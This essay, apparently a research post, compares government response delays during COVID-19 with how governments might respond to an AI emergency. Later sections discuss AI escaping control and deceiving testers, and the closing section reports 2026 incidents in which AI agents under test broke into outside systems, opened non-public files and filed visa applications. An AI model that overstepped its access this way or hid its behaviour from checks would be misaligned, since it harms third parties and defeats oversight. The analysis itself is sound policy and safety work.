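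FDA could have relaxed the rule sooner, but it expected CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, as such tests had in earlier outbreaks. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that because FDA had little contact with the public health laboratories, it was slow to realise how few of them could use the kit. The agencies had a joint task force to help laboratories adopt new tests in an emergency, but COVID-19 was the first emergency it had handled. The inspector general described the early rollout as a failure.

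On 29 February FDA began letting certified laboratories test as soon as they had checked their own test and told FDA, and gave them 15 working days to apply for authorisation. In mid-March it gave commercial manufacturers similar freedom and let states take responsibility for tests made by laboratories within their borders. FDA needed no new law for these changes, so the 25 days between the declaration and the first change were recognition and decision lag.

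A hospital laboratory with trained staff, machines and a published test design had almost everything it needed, and a survey of the country's resources in January would have counted it as ready. On 4 February, it lost legal permission to test because of a step the government took to speed up the response. By the definition used here, testing then became a build task for that laboratory. Predicting a government's speed therefore requires checking both what it already has and which rules begin to apply when it declares an emergency.

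Even with permission, laboratories could not immediately run large numbers of tests. By 1 March CDC had tested fewer than 500 people. The United States was running about 100,000 tests a day by the end of March and about 300,000 a day by the middle of May, according to the COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled state figures. Laboratories were short of swabs, chemicals and protective equipment in those months. South Korea, which was better prepared, was testing thousands of people a day by late February.

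Looser rules also caused problems. FDA authorised 117 COVID-19 tests by late May and worked with more than 400 developers, many of them inexperienced. It agreed to consider every application and received a record number, often of low quality. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, policies that let developers sell tests before a review, or without one, allowed some problematic tests onto the market, including serology tests, which look for antibodies from a past infection. Some of FDA's caution in February may therefore have been reasonable, though CDC had distributed faulty kits even after FDA reviewed its test.

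The dispute over hospital tests continued into the summer. On 19 August HHS told FDA to stop requiring prior review, including emergency authorisation, for tests that laboratories develop themselves, according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. HHS later withdrew that policy as well.

### England's Test and Trace service

Britain had a working test even earlier than the United States. The inquiry found that scientists had developed one by mid-January 2020, but the country had "no system of widespread testing, tracing or isolation for several months", according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. The existing system could handle only a small number of cases. In March the government gave up community testing and contact tracing because it didn't have enough tests, equipment or laboratory capacity.

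The health secretary announced a new testing and tracing programme in April. NHS Test and Trace began work in England on 28 May, about four and a half months after the test was ready. Its staff were to ask people who had tested positive whom they had met, and tell those contacts to isolate. This required laboratories, thousands of call handlers, a way to send them test results, and a database to manage the cases. UA.News reports the inquiry's view that the government had to build the system almost from scratch, despite earlier public health emergencies and pandemic exercises.

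However, universities and private companies already had laboratories, and local authorities already employed people who traced contacts for other infectious diseases. The inquiry found that ministers did not know the country's existing testing capacity and failed to work with these laboratories and local authorities. Some of the delay therefore came from overlooking or rejecting resources that could have been reused for testing and tracing.

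The contact tracing app is a useful comparison because its developers tried two approaches. Such apps use Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, to record which phones have been near each other. The first version sent these records to a central database, which would have given health officials more information. The government began a trial on the Isle of Wight in early May. But Apple restricted how apps could use Bluetooth when they were not open on the screen, and in testing the app detected only about 4 percent of iPhones, compared with 75 percent of Android phones.

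On 18 June the British government abandoned its first contact-tracing app and switched to a system that Apple and Google had built into their phones, which compares contacts on the phone itself. The replacement launched in England and Wales on 24 September, 98 days later. Germany had made the same switch in late April and launched its app on 16 June, after 51 days. Both governments used the same system, so its availability cannot explain why Britain took nearly twice as long. But the first British app would probably never have worked well, because the government did not control the phones it needed.

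Evaluations of Test and Trace disagree. In March 2021 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee said the service could not show that it had made a measurable difference to the course of the pandemic. The Covid inquiry later concluded that the service was "extremely effective" once established, according to LBC, but that it arrived too late and cost too much, at more than £25 billion. The two bodies may have been judging partly different things, since a service can process many tests and still prevent few infections if people do not isolate. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry found that people who had to isolate received too little financial and practical support.

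The replacement app has somewhat better evidence in its favour. Epidemiologists at Oxford, whose group had advised the government on contact tracing apps, estimated in *Nature* how many cases it had prevented by the end of 2020. Their two methods gave about 284,000 and 594,000, which shows how uncertain such estimates are. The app could also be disruptive. During one week of what newspapers called the "pingdemic", about 4.5 million people, or 7 percent of British adults, were isolating, and many could not work.

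### What officials could not see in February 2020

During February 2020, CDC's rules largely limited testing to people who were ill and had either travelled to China or been in contact with a known case. Tests were scarce, so it made some sense to use them on the people who seemed most likely to be infected. But the rules also made it hard to discover that the virus was spreading among other people, because few of them were tested.

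On 26 February CDC announced a case in California in a patient with no known link to travel or to another case. At about the same time, researchers in Seattle tested swabs from an influenza study for the new virus and found it in a teenager who had not been abroad. They had a working test but no approval to use it on the swabs, because their laboratory was not certified for clinical work and the participants had agreed only to influenza research.

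The missing tests also made the faster measures less useful. The first entry ban targeted China, the only place officials knew had a large outbreak. Genetic studies later traced most of New York's early cases to Europe, but Trump did not restrict entry from most of western Europe until mid-March. He could have signed that order just as quickly in February, but he did not know how far the virus had spread.

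Britain's inquiry thought 18 February would have been the best time to introduce travel restrictions, according to UA.News, because the virus was spreading little within the country and infection rates were higher abroad. Britain had confirmed only nine cases by then. That count was a poor guide for ministers because it depended on how many people had been tested. The best date is also easier to choose after several years of research. About 6.8 million people arrived by air in February and another 3.8 million in March.

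Hallett described the government as "effectively blind" to the spread of the virus. Hits Radio reports that halting community testing in March left ministers with limited data on transmission and symptoms. The inquiry found that the inability to test widely made later lockdowns more likely. When a government cannot tell who is infected, it cannot isolate only those people and their contacts, so it must either restrict nearly everyone or let the virus spread.

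Some of the missing information emerged only months later. US officials announced the country's first known death from COVID-19 on 29 February, in Washington state. On 21 April, the medical examiner in Santa Clara County, California, reported that tissue samples showed two people there had died of COVID-19 earlier, on 6 and 17 February. Both had died at home while CDC rules restricted testing, and it took 75 days to learn that the first had the virus.

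## How well do existing powers and money explain the speeds?

Comparing programmes within one institution provides only a few cases at a time. A table of the main tasks from 2020 provides more, from different countries and kinds of work. Its last column shows the number of days from the decision to act to the first effect, such as the first payment or an order coming into force. For US household payments and unemployment benefits, the count starts on 27 March, when the CARES Act became law.

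| Task | Main inputs in place | Inputs missing | Class | Days to first effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on entry from China | Immigration law, border officers | None | Reuse | 2 |
| California's stay-at-home order | Emergency and public health laws | None | Reuse | 0 |
| Title 42 border order | Public health law, border agents | A regulation on how to use the law | Reuse (arguable) | 0 |
| England's first lockdown | Public health law, police | None, though there was no plan | Reuse (arguable) | 3 |
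| England's second lockdown | The same, plus experience from the spring | None | Reuse | 5 |
| FDA permission for hospital laboratories to test | FDA's existing discretion | None | Reuse | 0 |
| Federal Reserve lending to securities dealers | Lending power, regular dealers | None | Reuse | 3 |
| Commercial paper fund | Lending power, money, an existing market | Little | Reuse | 28 |
| US payments to people with bank details on file | Tax records, law and money from the act | None | Reuse | 15 |
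| $600 unemployment supplement | Claimants' records, law and money | Staff, computing capacity | Build (arguable) | 25 on average |
| US unemployment benefits for the self-employed | Law and money | Earnings records, staff, computing capacity | Build | 38 on average |
| Extra 13 weeks of US unemployment benefits | Claimants' records, law and money | Staff, computing capacity | Build (arguable) | 50 on average |
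| UK furlough scheme | Payroll records, money | Online claims service, legal power | Build | 31, to opening of claims |
| UK self-employed scheme | Older tax records, money | Online claims service | Build | 48, to opening of claims |
| Main Street loans | Lending power, money | Loan officers, lender agreement, portal | Build | 97 |
| CDC test kits | Virus genome, research laboratory | Manufacturing procedures, staff | Build | About 45, to working kits |
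| NHS Test and Trace | Some laboratories and contact tracers | Call handlers, database, testing capacity | Build | 28 to 57 |
| Replacement contact-tracing app for England and Wales | Apple and Google's system | A finished app | Build | 98 |
| First US vaccine | Virus genome, earlier research | A vaccine, proof that it worked, doses | Build | 336, from genome to authorisation |

The median is 3 days for the reuse tasks and nearly seven weeks for the build tasks, but four rows could go in the other class. HHS had to issue a regulation for Title 42, so on a strict reading that order was a build task that took no time. England had no plan for its first lockdown, so that could also be a build task. The states already paid unemployment benefits, so the supplement and the extra 13 weeks look like reuse tasks on an overloaded system. If we move all four rows, the medians become 5 days and about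 six weeks, so the gap doesn't depend on how we classify them.

I would not put much weight on the exact medians, because the sample includes only well-documented tasks and anyone classifying them now already knows which were slow.

Another possibility is that governments are quicker at forbidding or permitting things than at supplying them. Six of the nine reuse tasks are orders or permissions, while every build task had to deliver money, a service or a product. Among the money programmes alone, the reuse tasks took 3, 15 and 28 days, and the build tasks took between 25 and 97. Reuse tasks still tended to be faster, but the pattern is weaker and rests on nine cases.

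The table also leaves out all the time before a decision, which is where some of the longest delays occurred.

### Powers that Britain did not use in time

British ministers could order people to stay at home under an existing law. ObiterJ (2025), a law blog, notes that they used the 1984 public health act, which also let them restrict travel, first while Parliament was not meeting and then throughout the pandemic. Moosavian, Walker and Blick, in *Coronavirus Legislative Responses in the UK*, criticise Parliament for rushing through new legislation when it already had this act and a general emergency law from 2004. That legislation supplied other powers, including the one behind the furlough scheme. A legal review in evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) rejected the case for an entirely new public health act.

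The regulations for the first lockdown came into force three days after Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced it on 23 March 2020, according to Hallett (2025), the second report of her inquiry. Most of the delay came before the announcement. BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* recounts that an alert about a mysterious viral illness appeared on 2 January on ProMed, a service that warns health workers of new diseases. SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, first met about the virus on 22 January. But the inquiry called February "a lost month". It found that Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, that month, and that government activity slowed during the school holiday.

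Some of this was recognition lag, because limited testing had hidden how far the virus had spread. The health department also gave ministers misleading assurances about its readiness, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated, and that the virus could overwhelm hospitals despite the government's plan to slow its spread. The government introduced voluntary measures on 16 March and waited another week to make them compulsory.

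The lack of a lockdown plan probably mattered too. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) describes a legally enforced stay-at-home order as "hitherto unimaginable". Officials could have written a plan in February with the staff they had, even if we call the plan a missing input and the lockdown a build task. They had not asked for one because they had not seriously considered a lockdown. The Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* concludes that by the time anyone did, it was too late to avoid a lockdown.

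### How much did the late lockdown cost?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the first lockdown should have come a week earlier. In a statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, said the evidence suggested that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 percent, or about 23,000.

One week could matter so much because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every *T* days until restrictions stop the growth, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by 2^(*d/T*), and deaths later rise by about the same factor. Dividing actual deaths by those in the model gives 1 / (1 − 0.48), or about 1.9, slightly less than one doubling. That increase is plausible for a one-week delay in mid-March, provided that the restrictions would have stopped the growth.

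The estimate is less certain than the inquiry first suggested. The inquiry's executive summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, a letter sent in February 2026, objected that this wording overstated confidence in the result. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist whose evidence supplied the 48 percent, also told the regulator that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of an earlier legal order. In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted that "established" was too definitive but defended the conclusion about timing, which he said rested on all the evidence.

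Other critics doubt that the lockdown had such a large effect. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average, and a study that found excess deaths were no lower in countries that acted earlier. I find these comparisons hard to interpret, since governments facing worse outbreaks had more reason to lock down early. But Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that in Britain, deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April, earlier than policymakers expected. Deaths from COVID-19 typically occur about three weeks after infection, so infections may have stopped rising around the time the lockdown began, partly because of the voluntary measures.

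A separate modelling study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, supports the claim that introducing distancing and lockdown late made England's first wave larger and longer. An inquiry witness writing in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided* reports that most witnesses thought the lockdown came a week late, and that Hancock, then health secretary, said three weeks. The writer complains that the inquiry heard little about how to control the virus without a lockdown. Critics and supporters of lockdowns can therefore agree that Britain acted too slowly but disagree about what it should have done.

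### The second lockdown in England

Autumn 2020 is a better test of whether having powers ready leads to prompt decisions. By then ministers had used the legal power, seen the virus spread once and paid people to stay at home. Hallett found that Johnson still did not announce England's second lockdown until 31 October, six weeks after advisers first recommended restrictions. The lockdown came into force five days later.

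On the morning of 18 September a senior official told Hancock that Johnson was warming to a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. By the end of the day Johnson preferred tougher local rules. Hallett accepts that Johnson's choices in the spring were hard, but criticises him for continuing to change his mind when he knew much more about the virus. A shorter lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November one shorter or unnecessary.

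The other UK governments acted at different speeds that autumn. Wales received advice on 5 October to tighten its restrictions and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later. Northern Ireland began a four-week lockdown on 16 October, although its advisers had wanted six weeks. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures, which the inquiry credits with avoiding a nationwide lockdown. Differences in the outbreaks may explain some of this variation, but a lack of legal powers does not.

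In March 2026 the UK government acknowledged that it had responded too slowly and said it had since changed its crisis structures.

### Why did WHO take so long to say the virus was airborne?

Early in the pandemic, WHO said that the virus did not spread through the air. On 23 December 2021 it changed a page on its website to say that people could catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles at short range. *The coronavirus is airborne* (Advisory Board, 2022) describes this change, summarising a report for Nature, *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022). WHO did not need a new law or delivery system to edit the page. Britain's SAGE had endorsed the importance of good ventilation on 23 July 2020, 17 months before WHO changed the page.

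Trish Greenhalgh, a health researcher at Oxford, blamed the training of the experts who advised WHO on infection control. In a passage of the Nature report reproduced by Slashdot, she said they followed the dominant medical thinking about how respiratory diseases spread, which turned out to be flawed for this virus. In an extract posted by Hasnain (2022), Sandman, another commentator in the report, saw "two failures": organisations are reluctant to change their minds, and reluctant to tell people when they have, because they fear losing credibility.

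WHO could have given existing experts on airborne particles more influence without training anyone, so any lack of expertise at WHO is a weak reason to call this a build task. A shortage of masks is a somewhat better excuse, because hospitals would have needed more tight-fitting masks to protect staff from airborne particles. The shortage might have justified cautious advice about who should wear which mask, but it did not prevent WHO from describing how the virus spread.

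The British government was similarly slow to update its public messages. The health department had promoted handwashing from early in the pandemic, and it could launch a second phase quickly, on 4 March 2020, because it was reusing an existing campaign. Handwashing was reasonable advice, but Hallett found that all four UK governments emphasised it for too long. In September, after SAGE had endorsed ventilation, the department introduced the slogan "Hands, Face, Space", which didn't mention air. David Halpern, who ran the government's behavioural science team, told the inquiry that he had "tried and lost the argument" to include it. The department added "Fresh Air" on 29 March 2021, 249 days after SAGE's endorsement.

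### How did developers produce a vaccine in 11 months?

The vaccine took longer than any other task in the table. We might expect this, since in January 2020 there was no vaccine against the new virus, no evidence about what would work and no supply of doses. It was still developed much faster than the mumps vaccine of the 1960s, often cited as the previous record, which took about four years.

Developers could, however, start from years of research on related viruses. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the discovery of MERS in 2012, scientists studied the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. They learned to make small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which helps the immune system learn to recognise the virus. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech used this method in their vaccine, which contains messenger RNA, a molecule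 that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells make the spike protein, so developers could begin designing the vaccine once they had the virus's genetic sequence.

They received that sequence on 10 January, and BioNTech began work later that month. After smaller trials had tested safety and compared doses, the main trial began on 27 July. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November. Britain was the first country to approve the vaccine, in early December, and the FDA authorised it on 11 December.

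The main trial was difficult to shorten because researchers had to wait for participants to catch COVID-19 in ordinary life. They gave half of about 44,000 people the vaccine and the rest a placebo, then compared the number of illnesses in each group. The final analysis used 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. Recruiting more people and the high infection rates that autumn made cases accumulate faster, but no amount of money could have eliminated the wait.

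Money did let manufacturing proceed alongside the trials. In July the US government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, also paid other companies to prepare production before their trials had finished. Some of this money would have been wasted if those vaccines had failed, but waiting for the results would have delayed the first large deliveries by months.

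Even so, the first authorisation came before distribution was running smoothly, and the number of Americans vaccinated by the end of December fell far short of the national goal.

### A corrected rule

The original explanation needs two changes. It should include the time before a decision, and it should depend on how long the missing inputs take to create, since merely counting them would not have predicted the difference between furlough and the vaccine. The total delay is then:

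*Total delay = recognition lag + decision lag + build time of the slowest missing input + delivery time*

The implementation lag is the build time plus the delivery time. For a reuse task, the build time is zero. The rule counts only the slowest missing input because a government can often create several at once, just as Pfizer expanded production during its vaccine trial. But when one input depends on another, the rule adds their build times, as with a vaccine that had to be designed before anyone could test it in people.

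England's first lockdown and the first US vaccine show how different the parts can be. For both, the count can start with the ProMed alert of 2 January:

| Stage | England's first lockdown | First US vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 71 days, until officials understood on 13 March that their strategy could fail | 8 days, until scientists published the genome on 10 January |
| Decision | 10 days, until the announcement on 23 March | Counted as 0, because some developers began almost at once |
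| Build | 0 days | 336 days, until authorisation on 11 December |
| Delivery | 3 days, until the regulations came into force on 26 March | 3 days, until the first vaccinations outside trials on 14 December |
| Total | 84 days | 347 days |

Some of these boundaries are debatable. The 8 days before the genome appeared could count as build time, because developers were waiting for data. BioNTech started later, so a few weeks of the 336 days were decision lag. If ministers knew enough to act in February, several weeks of the lockdown's recognition lag were also decision lag. Reclassifying those weeks would not change the total, and there would still be only three days between the announcement and the law.

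The stages can also overlap. HMRC started building the furlough service before it had formal legal authority, so adding up the length of each stage would overstate the total delay.

Better emergency laws could have brought the lockdown forward by at most 3 of the 84 days, whereas better testing and a quicker decision could have saved weeks. Quicker decisions in January would have brought the vaccine forward by at most a few weeks, and most of the possible time savings were in research, trials and manufacturing.

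We can therefore use a government's laws, money and staff to estimate roughly how long it will need to carry out a decision, but they are a poor guide to when officials will make that decision. We also cannot use them to predict whether officials will choose well. On 4 July 2020, for example, the UK government used existing powers to ease most of England's restrictions, even though its advisers had warned that this was high-risk.

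## Does a pattern from a pandemic carry over to AI?

The corrected rule comes from the response to one virus. While that virus was still spreading, people who study AI risk began arguing about whether such lessons apply to AI, and much of the argument was about how suddenly AI might change.

### Slow and fast takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to being powerful enough to transform the world. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) uses a definition by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a slow takeoff, world economic output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by ordinary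 standards. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within a year without first doubling over a complete four-year period.

Many people think a slow takeoff is safer, because AI would greatly change the economy and society before any system became more capable than humans. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* generally agrees, but does not accept that every feature of a slow takeoff makes it safer.

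Krakovna doubted that governments would make good use of the extra time that a slow AI takeoff would give them. That time should let them learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree early enough that they have a serious problem. She argued that they had the same opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. Governments had learned some lessons from SARS but failed to adapt them to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, and most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Some people were still dismissing the virus as "overblown" in March 2020, so anyone who acted in time risked appearing to overreact. She concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

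Matthew Barnett replied under the post that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus had appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff AI systems would gradually improve all over the world. He also expected the effects of AI to be as obvious as those of cars, while it took months of data analysis to show that COVID-19 was worse than seasonal flu.

Another commenter answered that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all given warning in the previous two decades. Krakovna agreed, but accepted that epidemics do not become steadily more severe the way AI may become more capable. She was less convinced that visible effects would lead people to worry about more powerful systems. If every home had a robot, she wrote, some people would point to their own harmless robot as evidence that the concerns were overblown.

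Krakovna also thought that the world's readiness before 2020 was the better comparison for a slow takeoff, and that the response during 2020 was the better comparison for a "medium" one, lasting months. The rule about response speeds comes from the 2020 response, so much of Barnett's objection doesn't apply to it. The rule requires an emergency that governments have time to respond to, but it doesn't require AI as a whole to develop like a pandemic. For example, a thief could steal a model's weights during any kind of takeoff.

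A commenter on the same post also objected that most institutions acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for the virus but would be fast enough if a slow takeoff gave them several years. The commenter also warned that AI might never produce an obvious crisis that pushes governments to decide quickly. This warning seems well founded, given how long Boris Johnson delayed England's second lockdown even during an obvious crisis.

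Krakovna later added mixed evidence about whether governments improve with practice. The UK delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", and both the UK and Canada banned travel over the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. But she believed governments generally reacted sooner to Omicron than to the original virus. Smaller AI disasters might therefore prepare institutions for larger ones, at least if the larger ones are similar.

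### Strong reactions that come late

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020) drew a more hopeful lesson about existential risks (X-risks), which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Governments planned badly, as its author had expected, but they and the public then reacted much more strongly than he and many others had predicted. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been almost certain that people would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected.

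The post describes a similar possible course for AI. Warning signs accumulate over a couple of years while officials say there is nothing to worry about, and people learn little from smaller disasters. Then opinion changes suddenly and governments restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. The outcome depends partly on luck. The post argues that the same late measures would have stopped COVID-19 completely if each person with the virus had infected only 1.5 to 2 others, but would have been clearly inadequate if each had infected eight.

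One commenter doubted that this kind of reaction would help with other risks, because people who isolated in 2020 were also protecting themselves. People can't avoid a stolen or runaway AI model by staying at home, so an AI response would probably depend more on official decisions, which were often the slowest part of the movement restrictions.

### When should the lessons transfer?

Kulveit and technicalities (a pseudonym) argue in *Hinges and crises* (2022) that COVID-19 is a useful comparison for a crisis if it lasts weeks or years rather than seconds or hours, governments have some role, the danger is at least partly visible, and the general public is involved in some way. They expect the lessons to be much less useful if an AI system escapes its developers' control and rapidly improves itself within hours.

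Duration matters most here, because a government that needs three days to carry out an order cannot use it against something that is over in three hours. In the scenarios Wasil and colleagues describe, people could misuse published weights for years, while loss of control could take days or months, so only its slower versions clearly last long enough for a government to respond. Visibility is also a problem, since loss of control and theft could both go unnoticed.

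The fourth condition matters less for predicting speed. A government can order a company to halt a model without involving the public, which may make the order easier to carry out.

### Differences that change the speed

Only a few companies develop frontier models, and they depend on a few chipmakers and data-centre providers. These companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China, according to the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). A letter to one company can be enough to halt a model if no one else holds the weights, whereas a lockdown had to reach a whole population. This should make the response faster than the pandemic rule implies, but only slightly at the delivery stage, because lockdown orders already took effect within days. The decision may also be easier, because halting one product disrupts fewer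 people than closing schools and shops. That advantage will shrink as hospitals, banks and other organisations come to rely on the same few models.

Software can also spread much faster than a virus. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers within a day. If it started on one computer and grew at a steady rate, the average doubling time was

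24 hours / log₂(200,000) ≈ 1.4 hours.

British infections doubled about once a week in March 2020, according to the inquiry's disputed figures. At that rate, a three-day delay would have increased infections by about a third, whereas a program doubling every 1.4 hours would infect every vulnerable computer well before three days had passed. The same official delay therefore does far more harm when the threat spreads faster, and an AI system that can act within minutes could do serious harm before anyone makes a decision.

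Software fixes can also spread quickly because, unlike vaccines, they don't have to be manufactured in millions of doses. By the evening of the WannaCry attack, an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. But a fix can go unused. Microsoft had released a repair for the underlying flaw in March, two months before the attack, and many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it.

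The response to an AI crisis is likely to be slower than the response to COVID-19 because the developer often holds the evidence of danger. In the pandemic, laboratories around the world could design tests once scientists had published the virus's genome. Wilkinson and colleagues write that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on developers' reports or on voluntary access. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about their systems' capabilities, and security reasons not to disclose weaknesses. This would lengthen the recognition lag, because a company could know of a problem for weeks before a government did. A developer that monitored its model well and reported promptly could instead shorten the lag, since it might notice a problem sooner than health officials could notice a new disease.

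Even with access, governments may find the evidence harder to interpret. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, Akash Wasil points out that scientists understand biological agents much better than frontier models, that AI threats are more varied than biological ones, and that companies' development of powerful models is less regulated than dangerous biological research. More of the tasks in an AI emergency may therefore be build tasks, because governments lack the expertise or legal power. They may also lack plans. According to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), China was the only country with a national plan for responding to an AI crisis. The article warns that Australia could fall back on its arrangements for cyberattacks, which are poorly suited to an AI crisis. A government could mistake such a response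 for a reuse task and discover only during the emergency that it has to build something new.

Rivalry mainly affects the decision lag. Companies lose revenue and ground to competitors when they stop, and governments fear falling behind other countries. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the United States had no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China could not accept outside inspection of confidential model weights. Borelli, in *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, argues that a plan to pace American progress would be futile unless China also paced its own. Closing its borders in 2020 could reduce a country's infections even if others kept theirs open, but a country that slows its AI development could still face dangerous models from abroad.

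Rivalry with China is a much stronger argument against a general slowdown than against halting one model that is causing harm. China's progress gives the United States little reason to keep running a model that is attacking American computers. Rivalry might even speed up the response to theft by a foreign state, because officials would treat the theft as an attack on national security. I therefore expect rivalry to delay broad restrictions considerably and narrow ones much less.

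An AI system may also conceal what it is doing. People without symptoms could spread COVID-19 unnoticed, but a working test could still find the virus, which could not change its behaviour in response to the test. A capable model might behave well during a test and differently afterwards, as in the loss-of-control scenario in which a model can deceive the people who check it. This would lengthen the recognition lag and could make it harder to decide when to end a restriction, because a good test result would be less reassuring. The pandemic record offers no way to estimate how much time concealment would add. Concealment would not matter in some emergencies, such as one in which criminals openly use a model whose weights are public.

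### How much can one pandemic tell us?

The 19 tasks in the 2020 table are not independent tests of the rule, because they took place during the same emergency, often under the same governments, and competed for the same staff. An unusual feature of that year could have affected many of them at once.

Chatham House compares the pandemic with the WannaCry ransomware attack and the financial crisis of 2007–08. Its researchers chose cases that differed in global impact and in the kind of response they drew. Central banks and finance ministries led a centralised response to the financial crisis, while companies and technical experts dealt with WannaCry through looser networks. The researchers call the international response to COVID-19 improvised.

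The researchers attribute the success of the financial response to four conditions: all the major economies suffered at once, suitable institutions already existed, officials understood how the damage was spreading, and a small number of bodies had the authority to act. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain for similar reasons, but to few international rules, because no institution had jurisdiction or a mechanism ready. COVID-19 had the scale and urgency to bring countries together, but WHO had no means of enforcement and governments blamed one another. The researchers conclude that governing through a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring systems already exist.

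Chatham House's finding agrees with the reuse explanation but supports it less than it seems to. Chatham House mainly asked which crises lead to lasting changes in governance, and a government can respond within days without making any. One of its three cases is also the pandemic itself. In the financial crisis, the four conditions occurred together, so we cannot tell how much existing institutions contributed on their own. The researchers also acknowledge that the success of the financial response remains disputed.

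The other two crises add a little evidence about speed. The Federal Reserve's first commercial paper fund, in 2008, could use an existing market. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but it was already operating and had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. These examples fit the rule. So does the failure to install Microsoft's patch, which resembles Britain's failure in early 2020 to use powers it already had. But these are only a few examples, and nobody selected them to test response times.

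*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* generalises further, arguing that the median outcome is the best guide to a future crisis and that people should mostly ignore the best and worst cases. A commenter objected that we do not know the range of outcomes for AI, and that the median could itself be a disaster. A median response time has a similar weakness. The commercial paper fund took far longer than the median reuse task of 2020, and a fast AI emergency could be over before either had taken effect.

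## How soon would governments know of an AI emergency?

In an AI emergency, the recognition lag usually has two stages. The developer has to notice what its model is doing, and then somebody has to tell a government. A law that makes companies report within days can shorten the second stage but does little to shorten the first.

Several incidents in 2026 allow a rough measurement of both. They involved AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to work through long tasks with little supervision. None came close to the emergencies that Wasil and colleagues describe, and some did no known damage, but they show how long developers can take to notice that a model has done something nobody asked it to do.

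### Five incidents

In July, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material that would help them pass a cybersecurity test. In June, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that those tests dated back to April. An incident in May involving Google's Gemini model was not publicly confirmed until September.

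In the fifth case, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its test models had submitted a visa application through the department's public website in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When a government knew | When the public knew |
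|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role by 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | May | By September | By September | September |
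| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | Late September | By 16 October | By 16 October |

"By" marks the latest possible date, since officials can read public announcements. In four of the five cases, at least 12 weeks passed between the first event and the date by which a government certainly knew. For comparison, British officials took 71 days in 2020 to understand that their strategy against the virus could fail. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters account published by CNA, similarly reports that AI firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

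Five cases are too few for a reliable average, and they probably make detection look quicker than it is, because the table cannot include incidents that nobody has noticed yet. But a more harmful incident would be more likely to have a victim who notices, as Hugging Face did.

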